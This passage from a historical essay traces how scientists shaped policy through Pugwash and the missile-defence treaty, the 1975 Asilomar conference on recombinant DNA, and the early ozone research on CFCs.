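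Scientists also did much to create the public pressure. The biologist Barry Commoner led a committee in St Louis that explained the dangers of fallout and contradicted the reassurances of the Atomic Energy Commission. Pauling picketed the White House. Both men worked in public, whereas the Pugwash leadership preferred to avoid publicity and found Pauling troublesome, though he attended four of the conferences. The scientists who frightened the public were mostly not the ones who advised the president, and the treaty probably needed both groups. Advisers such as Wiesner could help a president who already wanted a ban to understand what was possible, and people like Pauling and Commoner gave him a political reason to want one.

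### Losing Washington while persuading Moscow

Rubinson considers the period around the treaty the high point of the American group's political influence during the Cold War. That period ended soon after Lyndon Johnson became president. In September 1964 Wiesner and Doty cabled from a conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, to ask for the usual presidential greeting. Bundy, by then Johnson's national security adviser, refused. A State Department official had warned him that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year, because Congress had criticised Pugwash.

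Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear. He found no comments on Pugwash from 1963 or 1964 in the Congressional Record, which reports floor debates. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee was still interested, and its *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) covered the conferences up to October of that year and examined Soviet attempts to influence them. Johnson also feared Dodd personally, and said he would be "destroyed" if the senator ever accused him of being soft on communism.

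The scientists' public statements made matters worse. At Karlovy Vary they announced that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, called the conference a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policy. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT who ran the American group, replied that a little Soviet propaganda was worth tolerating for access to influential scientists in Eastern Europe. Later statements against the Vietnam War angered officials further. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned Feld not to lose the State Department altogether, because Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that officials were discussing but had not yet adopted. The department sent no official representative, so that it could disown the results, but it kept some contact by discreetly briefing American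 participants before they left.

In these same years, American scientists were trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous. This is the argument for which historians give Pugwash the most credit.

One reason was the arms race. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow, eventually building 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal, enough to overwhelm the Soviet defences many times over. The interceptors therefore left Moscow no safer than before.

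The other reason was that a defence might lead either side to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200 of them. If one side launches everything, 800 warheads get through. But if it strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's warheads on the ground, the other has only 150 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack may therefore work well against what remains after a first strike. If both sides know this, each has a reason to attack before the other does.

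Many Soviet scientists found the argument strange. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming, and a weapon that could only shoot down missiles seemed plainly defensive. Evangelista and colleagues note that even the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept the idea of keeping the peace by leaving both sides open to retaliation. The Japanese participants objected because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and disliked seeing the Americans and Soviets treat deterrence as the starting point.

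American scientists presented the case against missile defence at a conference in India in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, appears to have been deeply sceptical, although accounts of his views vary. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he had become more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. Much of the persuasion took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash and which Doty and Millionshchikov co-chaired. An annual conference would probably not have been enough, because the Americans needed to return to the argument several times with people who had come to trust them.

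The argument had not yet persuaded the Soviet leadership. In June 1967 Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey and urged him to agree to limits on missile defence. Kosygin refused. He regarded defensive weapons as moral and could not see why anyone would want to limit them.

The Soviet scientists did not all agree either. At a Pugwash conference that year a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. In December 1967 Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group. The following summer the Soviet government agreed to talks on strategic weapons, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which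 allowed each side only two defensive sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that the Pugwash conferences reached the two superpowers. He argues that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits as a result. Each step is supported by different evidence.

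There is good evidence that the Pugwash meetings changed the minds of Soviet participants. The clearest example is Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, and if he changed his mind, others probably did too. The Americans had already worked out the argument at home and used Pugwash to pass it on, so the meetings did not produce a new idea.

Soviet scientists might have learned the arguments against missile defence without the conferences. They could read American journals, and some Soviet citizens who never attended a conference came to oppose missile defence through reading and reflection. Evangelista notes that these people were unusually independent in their views of Soviet policy. The meetings probably made a difference for more conventional scientists. American articles discussed what was good for the United States, but an American they had known for years could explain why limits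 were also good for the Soviet Union and answer objections.

The evidence is weakest on the most important step, whether Soviet participants influenced their leaders. Some had personal or institutional ties to the small group that decided arms control policy, including Kosygin and the Communist Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev. But historians have found very little record of what the scientists told them. Soviet secrecy may explain the lack of records, so it is not strong evidence against Evangelista's account, but he has to infer influence from access and timing.

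Sceptics can explain the leaders' decision without the scientists. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. They had heard the case against missile defence directly from American officials, at Glassboro and again in the negotiations. After 1967 they were also worried about an American missile defence programme, so they had something to gain from a mutual limit. Their own system was also performing badly. Evangelista replies that none of these reasons was decisive and that some Soviet officials still had hopes for the technology.

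The dispute therefore depends on whether the leaders still believed in missile defence. If they did, their wish for better relations does not seem enough to explain why they gave it up, and the scientists' advice becomes important. On the surviving evidence, the two possibilities are about equally likely. Even if the leaders still believed in missile defence, the scientists succeeded because their leaders already had other reasons to agree.

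The treaty also had a limited effect on the arms race. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, so the treaty did not prevent the build-up that the American scientists had feared. Its main value was probably diplomatic. Together with a companion agreement on offensive missiles, it showed that the two sides could negotiate limits on their most important weapons, and it made later negotiations easier.

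Millionshchikov claimed much more for Pugwash in his September 1972 report seeking continued government support. Evangelista lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals: the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the agreement on offensive missiles. That is nearly every major arms control agreement of the period. Millionshchikov's description of how the conferences worked is more believable, because it is modest and fits what historians know of the Soviet delegates' connections. He wrote that the conferences brought together people who understood the problems and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them.

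American testimony is also favourable. Rubinson's literature review for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky summarises, cites people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties who credited Pugwash directly. But some of them, like Wiesner, had attended the conferences, and none of them could have seen how the Soviet leaders reached their decision.

Kraft and Sachse think that historians have worried too much about influence. The organisers avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, and it is hard to say whether a private conversation that an official later repeats should count as influence. They suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. But an organisation can survive because its members value it, whether or not governments listen, so people who want to know if the method would work again still need to ask about influence.

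Evangelista gives the scientists only part of the credit. Among the conditions that helped, he lists the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race to the weaker Soviet economy, and Soviet memories of the Second World War. He also asks whether scientists in China have the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had. That matters to anyone hoping to repeat the method there, including the Chinese and Western scientists who now meet to discuss AI.

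Von Hippel puts more weight on the public. At a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in November 2025, he said that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. The ABM Treaty is one of his examples. In 1967 Johnson gave in to political pressure and approved a national missile defence system, and the army planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. According to von Hippel, Congress did not begin to listen to the scientists who had been criticising the system until the residents of those suburbs objected. It eventually turned against the system. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, was left with a programme that he could hardly defend at home but could still trade for limits on the Soviet one.

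This explains the American half of the treaty better than the Soviet half, since Soviet citizens had no comparable way to protest. Much as Evangelista does, von Hippel attributes Moscow's decision to Soviet scientists persuading their leaders in private. In the United States, scientists who had lost influence with the president worked through Congress instead, but they depended on suburban protesters. Most of these protesters were worried about having nuclear missiles near their homes, not about the stability of deterrence.

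## 1973 to 1980: the Asilomar conference and the rules for recombinant DNA

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were mainly trying to restrain their own laboratories, and the government agency that funded most of them was willing to help. The Pugwash scientists, by contrast, were trying to change the policies of two governments.

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. The enzyme EcoRI made this much easier because it leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA it has cut. A researcher could splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the frog gene every time it divided.

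Researchers usually worked with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. If they gave it a gene from a virus that causes tumours, laboratory workers could easily swallow some of the altered bacteria, because people still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth. The bacteria might then settle in a worker's gut, spread to other people and pass the gene to other kinds of bacteria. Nobody knew how likely this was, and many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and had little experience of handling germs.

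### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer class about a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. The fullest account is Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA, so he was describing a policy he had helped to make.

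Others were worried too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the story, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about 80 other people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight.

The question became urgent in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the dangers. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the letter so that the academy could not quietly ignore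 it.

The academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met in April 1974, and one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), known as the Berg letter, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The 11 signatories also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

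Most recombinant DNA research could continue under the letter, although people call it a moratorium. Berg later explained to the DNA Learning Center, in *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that the group did not think every experiment was dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' 1939 attempt to keep fission research secret, which had limited success. The biologists asked for much less, because their colleagues could keep publishing and only had to postpone some experiments until a meeting a few months away.

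The signatories also gave something up. Boyer and Cohen had invented the method that made the experiments easy, and David Baltimore put aside polio research that would have used it. Historians generally write that everyone observed the moratorium, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation is known.

### Four days at Asilomar

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Most of the guests were doing recombinant DNA research or planning to, and five were from the Soviet Union. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

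On the second day a working group on plasmids proposed elaborate precautions, stricter for the experiments it thought more dangerous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of the working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted that they probably had too little. Anderson and another British scientist also presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the meeting gave this little attention.

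Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge in England, offered part of the solution. He led a session on "biological containment", designing bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Some participants stayed up that night to work on a safer virus, and by morning they had a design on paper. Researchers could use weakened organisms in place of ordinary ones for much the same work at less risk. This also made agreement easier, because a scientist who accepted them did not have to give up an experiment.

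On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that society should weigh the risks and benefits of their research, and that they were not competent to do so alone. Roger Dworkin explained how people harmed in an accident might sue them, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg's recollection that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson thought the session made the scientists determined to show that they could finish what they had started. It probably affected their willingness to agree more than the content of the rules, because the working groups and Brenner had already supplied most of the ideas.

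The organisers spent that night writing a draft, and Berg had until noon the next day to get it approved. The participants argued about the details all morning. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen said he could not support wording he had not seen. The organisers revised the text afterwards, so the participants had agreed to its principles and main recommendations more than to its exact terms.

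The new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the draft as interim rules for laboratories with federal money.

### How the rules worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is the final version. Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, each of which included the precautions of the level below.

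| Level of risk | Main physical precautions | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Ordinary laboratory strains |
| Low | No sucking liquids up by mouth; access for staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Ordinary strains until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
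| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all the DNA of a monkey and copy the fragments in *E. coli*. Some fragments might contain hidden viruses, and a monkey virus is more likely than a frog virus to infect people. The rules therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria. For frog DNA, a low-risk laboratory and the safest strain available were enough. If the researcher later purified a single monkey gene, knew what it did and could judge it harmless, work on that gene could also move to a low-risk laboratory. This gave scientists a reason to learn more about the danger, because what they learned could allow them to work under less strict conditions.

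A few experiments were too dangerous for any level of containment. Scientists were to put off copying DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The published statement had no procedure for checking that laboratories complied. The organisers sent the academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work, but in practice the NIH enforced the rules. It issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that they graded laboratories from P1, with standard good practice, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. A second scale graded the bacteria. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain, and EK2 was a weakened version of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside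 the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the weakened strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but press coverage of Asilomar made it a public issue. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. After a hearing that lasted until one in the morning, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents, which included a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

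The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It then recommended letting the research go ahead, and the city passed a law that in effect made the NIH guidelines compulsory there. People with no stake in the research had learned enough in a few months to reach nearly the same rules as the experts, which counts against the fears some scientists had about involving the public.

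Members of Congress went further. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, but none became law. Berg and others lobbied hard against them, and Kennedy dropped his own bill in the face of their opposition. The scientists showed considerable leverage over Congress in preventing a law, although public alarm was also fading by then.

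New evidence helped them. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter pointing out that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. That record could not rule out a rare disaster. Even if each study had had a one in 100 chance of causing noticeable harm, there was about an 8 per cent chance that none of the 250 would have done so. There was better evidence about the bacterium itself, K-12. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that it was unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ, much as Anderson had argued at Asilomar.

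The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, but it did not abandon the guidelines. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the biosafety protocols from Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

Because the danger turned out to be slight, nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a serious one. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an institute that works on AI risk, imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Grace also found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed.

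### Why the biologists went along

Molecular biology was a small field, and the people who called for the moratorium were among its leaders. They met several times a year and shared enzymes and viruses. Anyone who ignored the Berg letter would have had to publish the results where its signers would see them.

Peer pressure had failed before, however. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was worried about some hybrid viruses in his laboratory and would share them only with researchers who agreed to take precautions. The NIH eventually required a signed memorandum, but Fredrickson reports that a number of the researchers did not keep to it. With the later recombinant DNA guidelines, the NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold support from scientists who broke the rules. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although Grace found that they generally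 did.

The biologists had also acted before there was much money to be made, though commercial interest had already begun. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference. If it had become public then, the scientists' wish to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

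Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and laboratories were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that researchers at UCSF broke the rules during that race, and sees little evidence that the technology was effectively regulated. The breach suggests that compliance became harder once laboratories expected a valuable product, though one known case cannot show that most laboratories ignored the rules.

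Fear of legislation also influenced the scientists. In 1974 Baltimore told an audience at MIT that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. Cobb thinks the participants eventually accepted rules because they feared the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. That threat would have had no effect on scientists who were sure the government would never regulate them.

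### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the meeting had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Stevens and Newman, who campaign against human genetic engineering, quote him in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025). The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky thought the participants had assessed only the experiments that scientists wanted to do, and had ignored what companies or others might do with the technique.

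The public was absent as well. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not be trusted to regulate the field alone, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, makes a stronger accusation. In a message quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would write voluntary controls. She argues that this purpose required the organisers to leave out the most fundamental questions, about future military, industrial and medical uses. The Berg letter had proposed an NIH committee seven months before the conference, and the committee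 was ready to adopt the conference's draft within a day. That timing fits her account, but it fits equally well if the scientists simply wanted practical rules quickly and went to the agency most able to enforce them.

The historian Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the Asilomar conference's legacy, more than any particular rule, is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Scientists in other fields have borrowed this model, including the AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on a set of principles. Yi counts Hurlbut among the critics who think the recombinant DNA conference treated risk too narrowly, as a technical problem.

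The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. In 1975 many people thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the problem, though one working group did warn of military uses and recommended banning them by treaty. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. At the end of the conference a Soviet delegate told the others that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. In 1979 a secret Soviet weapons facility accidentally released anthrax spores that killed 66 people, according to the Hoover Institution.

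Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, since the Soviet government was already breaking a treaty. But the episode is a warning about agreements between scientists from rival states. The American hosts had no way to verify what the Soviet government was doing, and they learned nothing about it from their friendly relations with Soviet colleagues.

Defenders of the conference reply that it succeeded because it was narrow. The participants had four days and one practical question, which they could settle with a vote. Grace notes that a similar process failed for stem-cell research, where the main disputes were not scientific. Berg believed that the scientists won public trust by raising the danger themselves. The NIH could also loosen its guidelines within a few years, which might have been harder with a federal law. Baltimore told Distillations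 that "things would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted.

The defenders are probably right that a debate on human genetic engineering would have prevented agreement in four days. Their case for excluding the public from the safety discussion is weaker, because the Cambridge board handled that subject well.

When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. He later became proud of the conference but doubted that it could be repeated. In a 2008 essay in Nature, he pointed out that most of the researchers in 1975 had worked for public institutions, whereas many now worked for companies. He also thought that newer disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved ethical and religious conflicts that such a meeting could not resolve.

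### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents went to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups as well as biologists. They also widened the agenda to include biological weapons, the use of AI in biotechnology, and "mirror life". Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and people might have no defence against them.

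The participants drafted short documents, called entreaties, rather than a single conclusion, and published any that at least 10 per cent of those attending endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed. One condemns biological weapons, which the organisers of 1975 had kept off the agenda. But an entreaty needed only about 30 supporters, so its publication is little evidence of what the other 270 people thought. The wider agenda answered some of the old criticisms but prevented the kind of agreement that had made the first meeting influential.

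In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), 49 organisations and 41 individuals challenged the conference's democratic legitimacy. Stevens and Newman complained that the organisers had refused entry to at least one scientist critical of the technology.

Containment has become much harder since 1975, when a researcher needed a laboratory, and usually a public grant, to do a forbidden experiment. In one example from the AI sessions, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left out data on viruses that infect people. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

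Cobb, who attended, concluded that people should argue about a technology before it becomes a business, because large financial interests soon make it very difficult to restrict. He also noticed that the participants said little about the Trump administration's attacks on science and its funding. A few worried about them over meals or late-night drinks, but most seemed to him to be in denial. In 1975, biologists could take NIH support for granted.

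## 1974 to 1992: ozone scientists and the Montreal Protocol

The chemists who warned about CFCs could not remove the danger by changing their own laboratory work, as the molecular biologists had. Chemical companies made the gases, people in most countries used them, and gas from a spray can in Ohio could thin the ozone over Australia. Only governments could stop this, and the American and British governments were unwilling to for much of the 1980s.

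CFCs sold well because they hardly react with anything. From the 1930s they replaced ammonia and sulphur dioxide in refrigerators, since they aren't flammable or poisonous. Manufacturers later used them to push hairspray out of cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic parts.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Most pollutants leave the atmosphere within days or months, because rain washes them out or they react with short-lived molecules in the air and break down. CFCs barely dissolve in water and do not take part in those reactions, so they stay in the air while winds mix them around the world. Over several years, some rise into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up and contains most of the world's ozone. CFC-12, a common type, lasts about a century on average.

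Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. It absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. It also shields the CFCs below it from the most energetic ultraviolet light. Once CFCs rise above most of the ozone, that light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule.

The free chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

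ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight steadily produces at that height. The two oxygen atoms join to form another molecule of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine is free to react with another ozone molecule. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

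The cycle stops temporarily when chlorine combines with other gases to form hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. To predict the total ozone loss, scientists had to calculate how quickly chlorine moves in and out of these compounds. According to the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 reactions driven by light take place in the stratosphere, and most computer models included only about 150 of them or fewer. The models could easily be wrong about the amount of ozone lost even if the basic cycle was right.

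Waiting for better models was risky because CFCs stay in the air so long. If governments acted only after they could see the damage, the CFCs already released would go on destroying ozone for decades.

### The warning of 1974

The British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs throughout the atmosphere, using a detector he had built himself, but he assumed they were harmless. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what eventually happened to the chemicals. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, worked out that only ultraviolet light in the stratosphere was likely to break them down. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently been studying how chlorine could destroy ozone.

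Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in Nature in June 1974. It got little publicity until September, when they presented it at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. They calculated that if companies kept making CFCs at the current rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone. Nobody had yet observed any loss, or even detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

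With help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that specialises in lawsuits, they also held a press conference and called for a boycott and a ban on aerosols containing CFCs. They warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on replacing the gases, recounts the campaign.

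The aerosol industry fought back. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and companies worked privately to discourage federal funding for research likely to find fault with CFCs. The trade magazine Aerosol Age suggested that Molina and Rowland were KGB agents. But manufacturers had also been funding research since before the warning. In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to discuss where the gases went, and 19 companies set up a programme that eventually spent at least $20 million on studies at universities and government laboratories.

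Consumers and a few companies moved faster than the federal government. Oregon and some cities banned CFC aerosols. SC Johnson, a maker of household sprays, switched to other propellants and advertised the change, and competitors followed. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis and estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7 per cent, with a range of 2 to 20. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had already stopped using CFCs in sprays by the time federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978.

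The other propellants were also much cheaper, so the aerosol ban does not show that scientists could make a government accept an expensive restriction on a useful product. But scientists did persuade the public to act on a prediction before anyone had seen the damage.

### The stall after 1980

CFCs were harder to replace in their remaining uses, which were refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and cleaning. In October 1980, under President Carter, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was considering a limit on total CFC production. Companies that made or used CFCs formed the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limit. Ronald Reagan won the presidential election that November. His first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, let the plan lapse and later wrote about the ozone problem as if it had been a passing scare.

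The forecasts had also become less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent. After laboratories measured some of the reactions more accurately, it lowered the figure to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The Academy concluded each time that CFCs destroyed ozone, but officials who did not want to regulate could now point to a falling estimate from the country's most respected scientific body.

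The estimates also depended heavily on future CFC use, which scientists could not determine from chemistry. In one set of projections, the harm to public health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. By the mid-1980s, growing demand for foam, refrigeration and solvents had brought world production back to about its level before the aerosol ban.

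### A lawsuit and a joint assessment

The campaign recovered partly because Congress had acted while ozone was still a popular cause. In 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate any substance reasonably expected to damage the stratosphere and so endanger health. In 1984 the NRDC sued the agency for failing to do so. The EPA settled, and the court's timetable required it to propose rules, or explain why none were necessary, by May 1987 and make a final decision that November. The court later allowed it more time.

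A hostile agency might have met the deadline by deciding to do nothing. But Gorsuch had resigned in 1983 during a scandal over the clean-up of toxic waste, and Lee Thomas, who led the EPA from 1985, took the ozone problem seriously and saw the deadline as a reason to hurry. The deadline also meant that American companies might soon face limits at home while their foreign competitors faced none, which gave them a reason to prefer a treaty that covered everyone.

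Scientists were meanwhile making it harder for governments to choose among conflicting reports. Until the mid-1980s, several countries had produced their own assessments, and diplomats could quote whichever suited them. Robert Watson, a NASA chemist, organised a single assessment with about 150 scientists from several countries. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme and others sponsored it, and it was published in three volumes in 1986. The scientists found that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. The assessment contained no policy recommendations, but delegates who disputed its figures now had to contradict scientists from their own countries as well as American ones.

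The diplomats had made less progress. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, among substances that might affect the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community had wanted a cap on factory capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt its own existing policy. The two sides put off the argument and agreed to negotiate a separate protocol on CFCs, with a target date of 1987.

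### The hole over Halley Bay

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that much of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. British scientists had measured ozone there since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with others that it absorbs weakly. Less ozone overhead lets more of the strongly absorbed light through.

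They measured the ozone in Dobson units. A hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency. In the 1960s the October average at Halley Bay had been about 300 units, or three millimetres. By 1984 it was about 200. The models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades.

Others had already measured low ozone over Antarctica without understanding what it meant. Japanese scientists had published low readings from their own Antarctic station in 1984 but had not drawn attention to them. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its data-processing software had flagged the lowest as possible errors. In 1986 NASA scientists used the satellite's records to confirm that the loss extended over the whole continent, and their coloured maps made the "ozone hole" famous.

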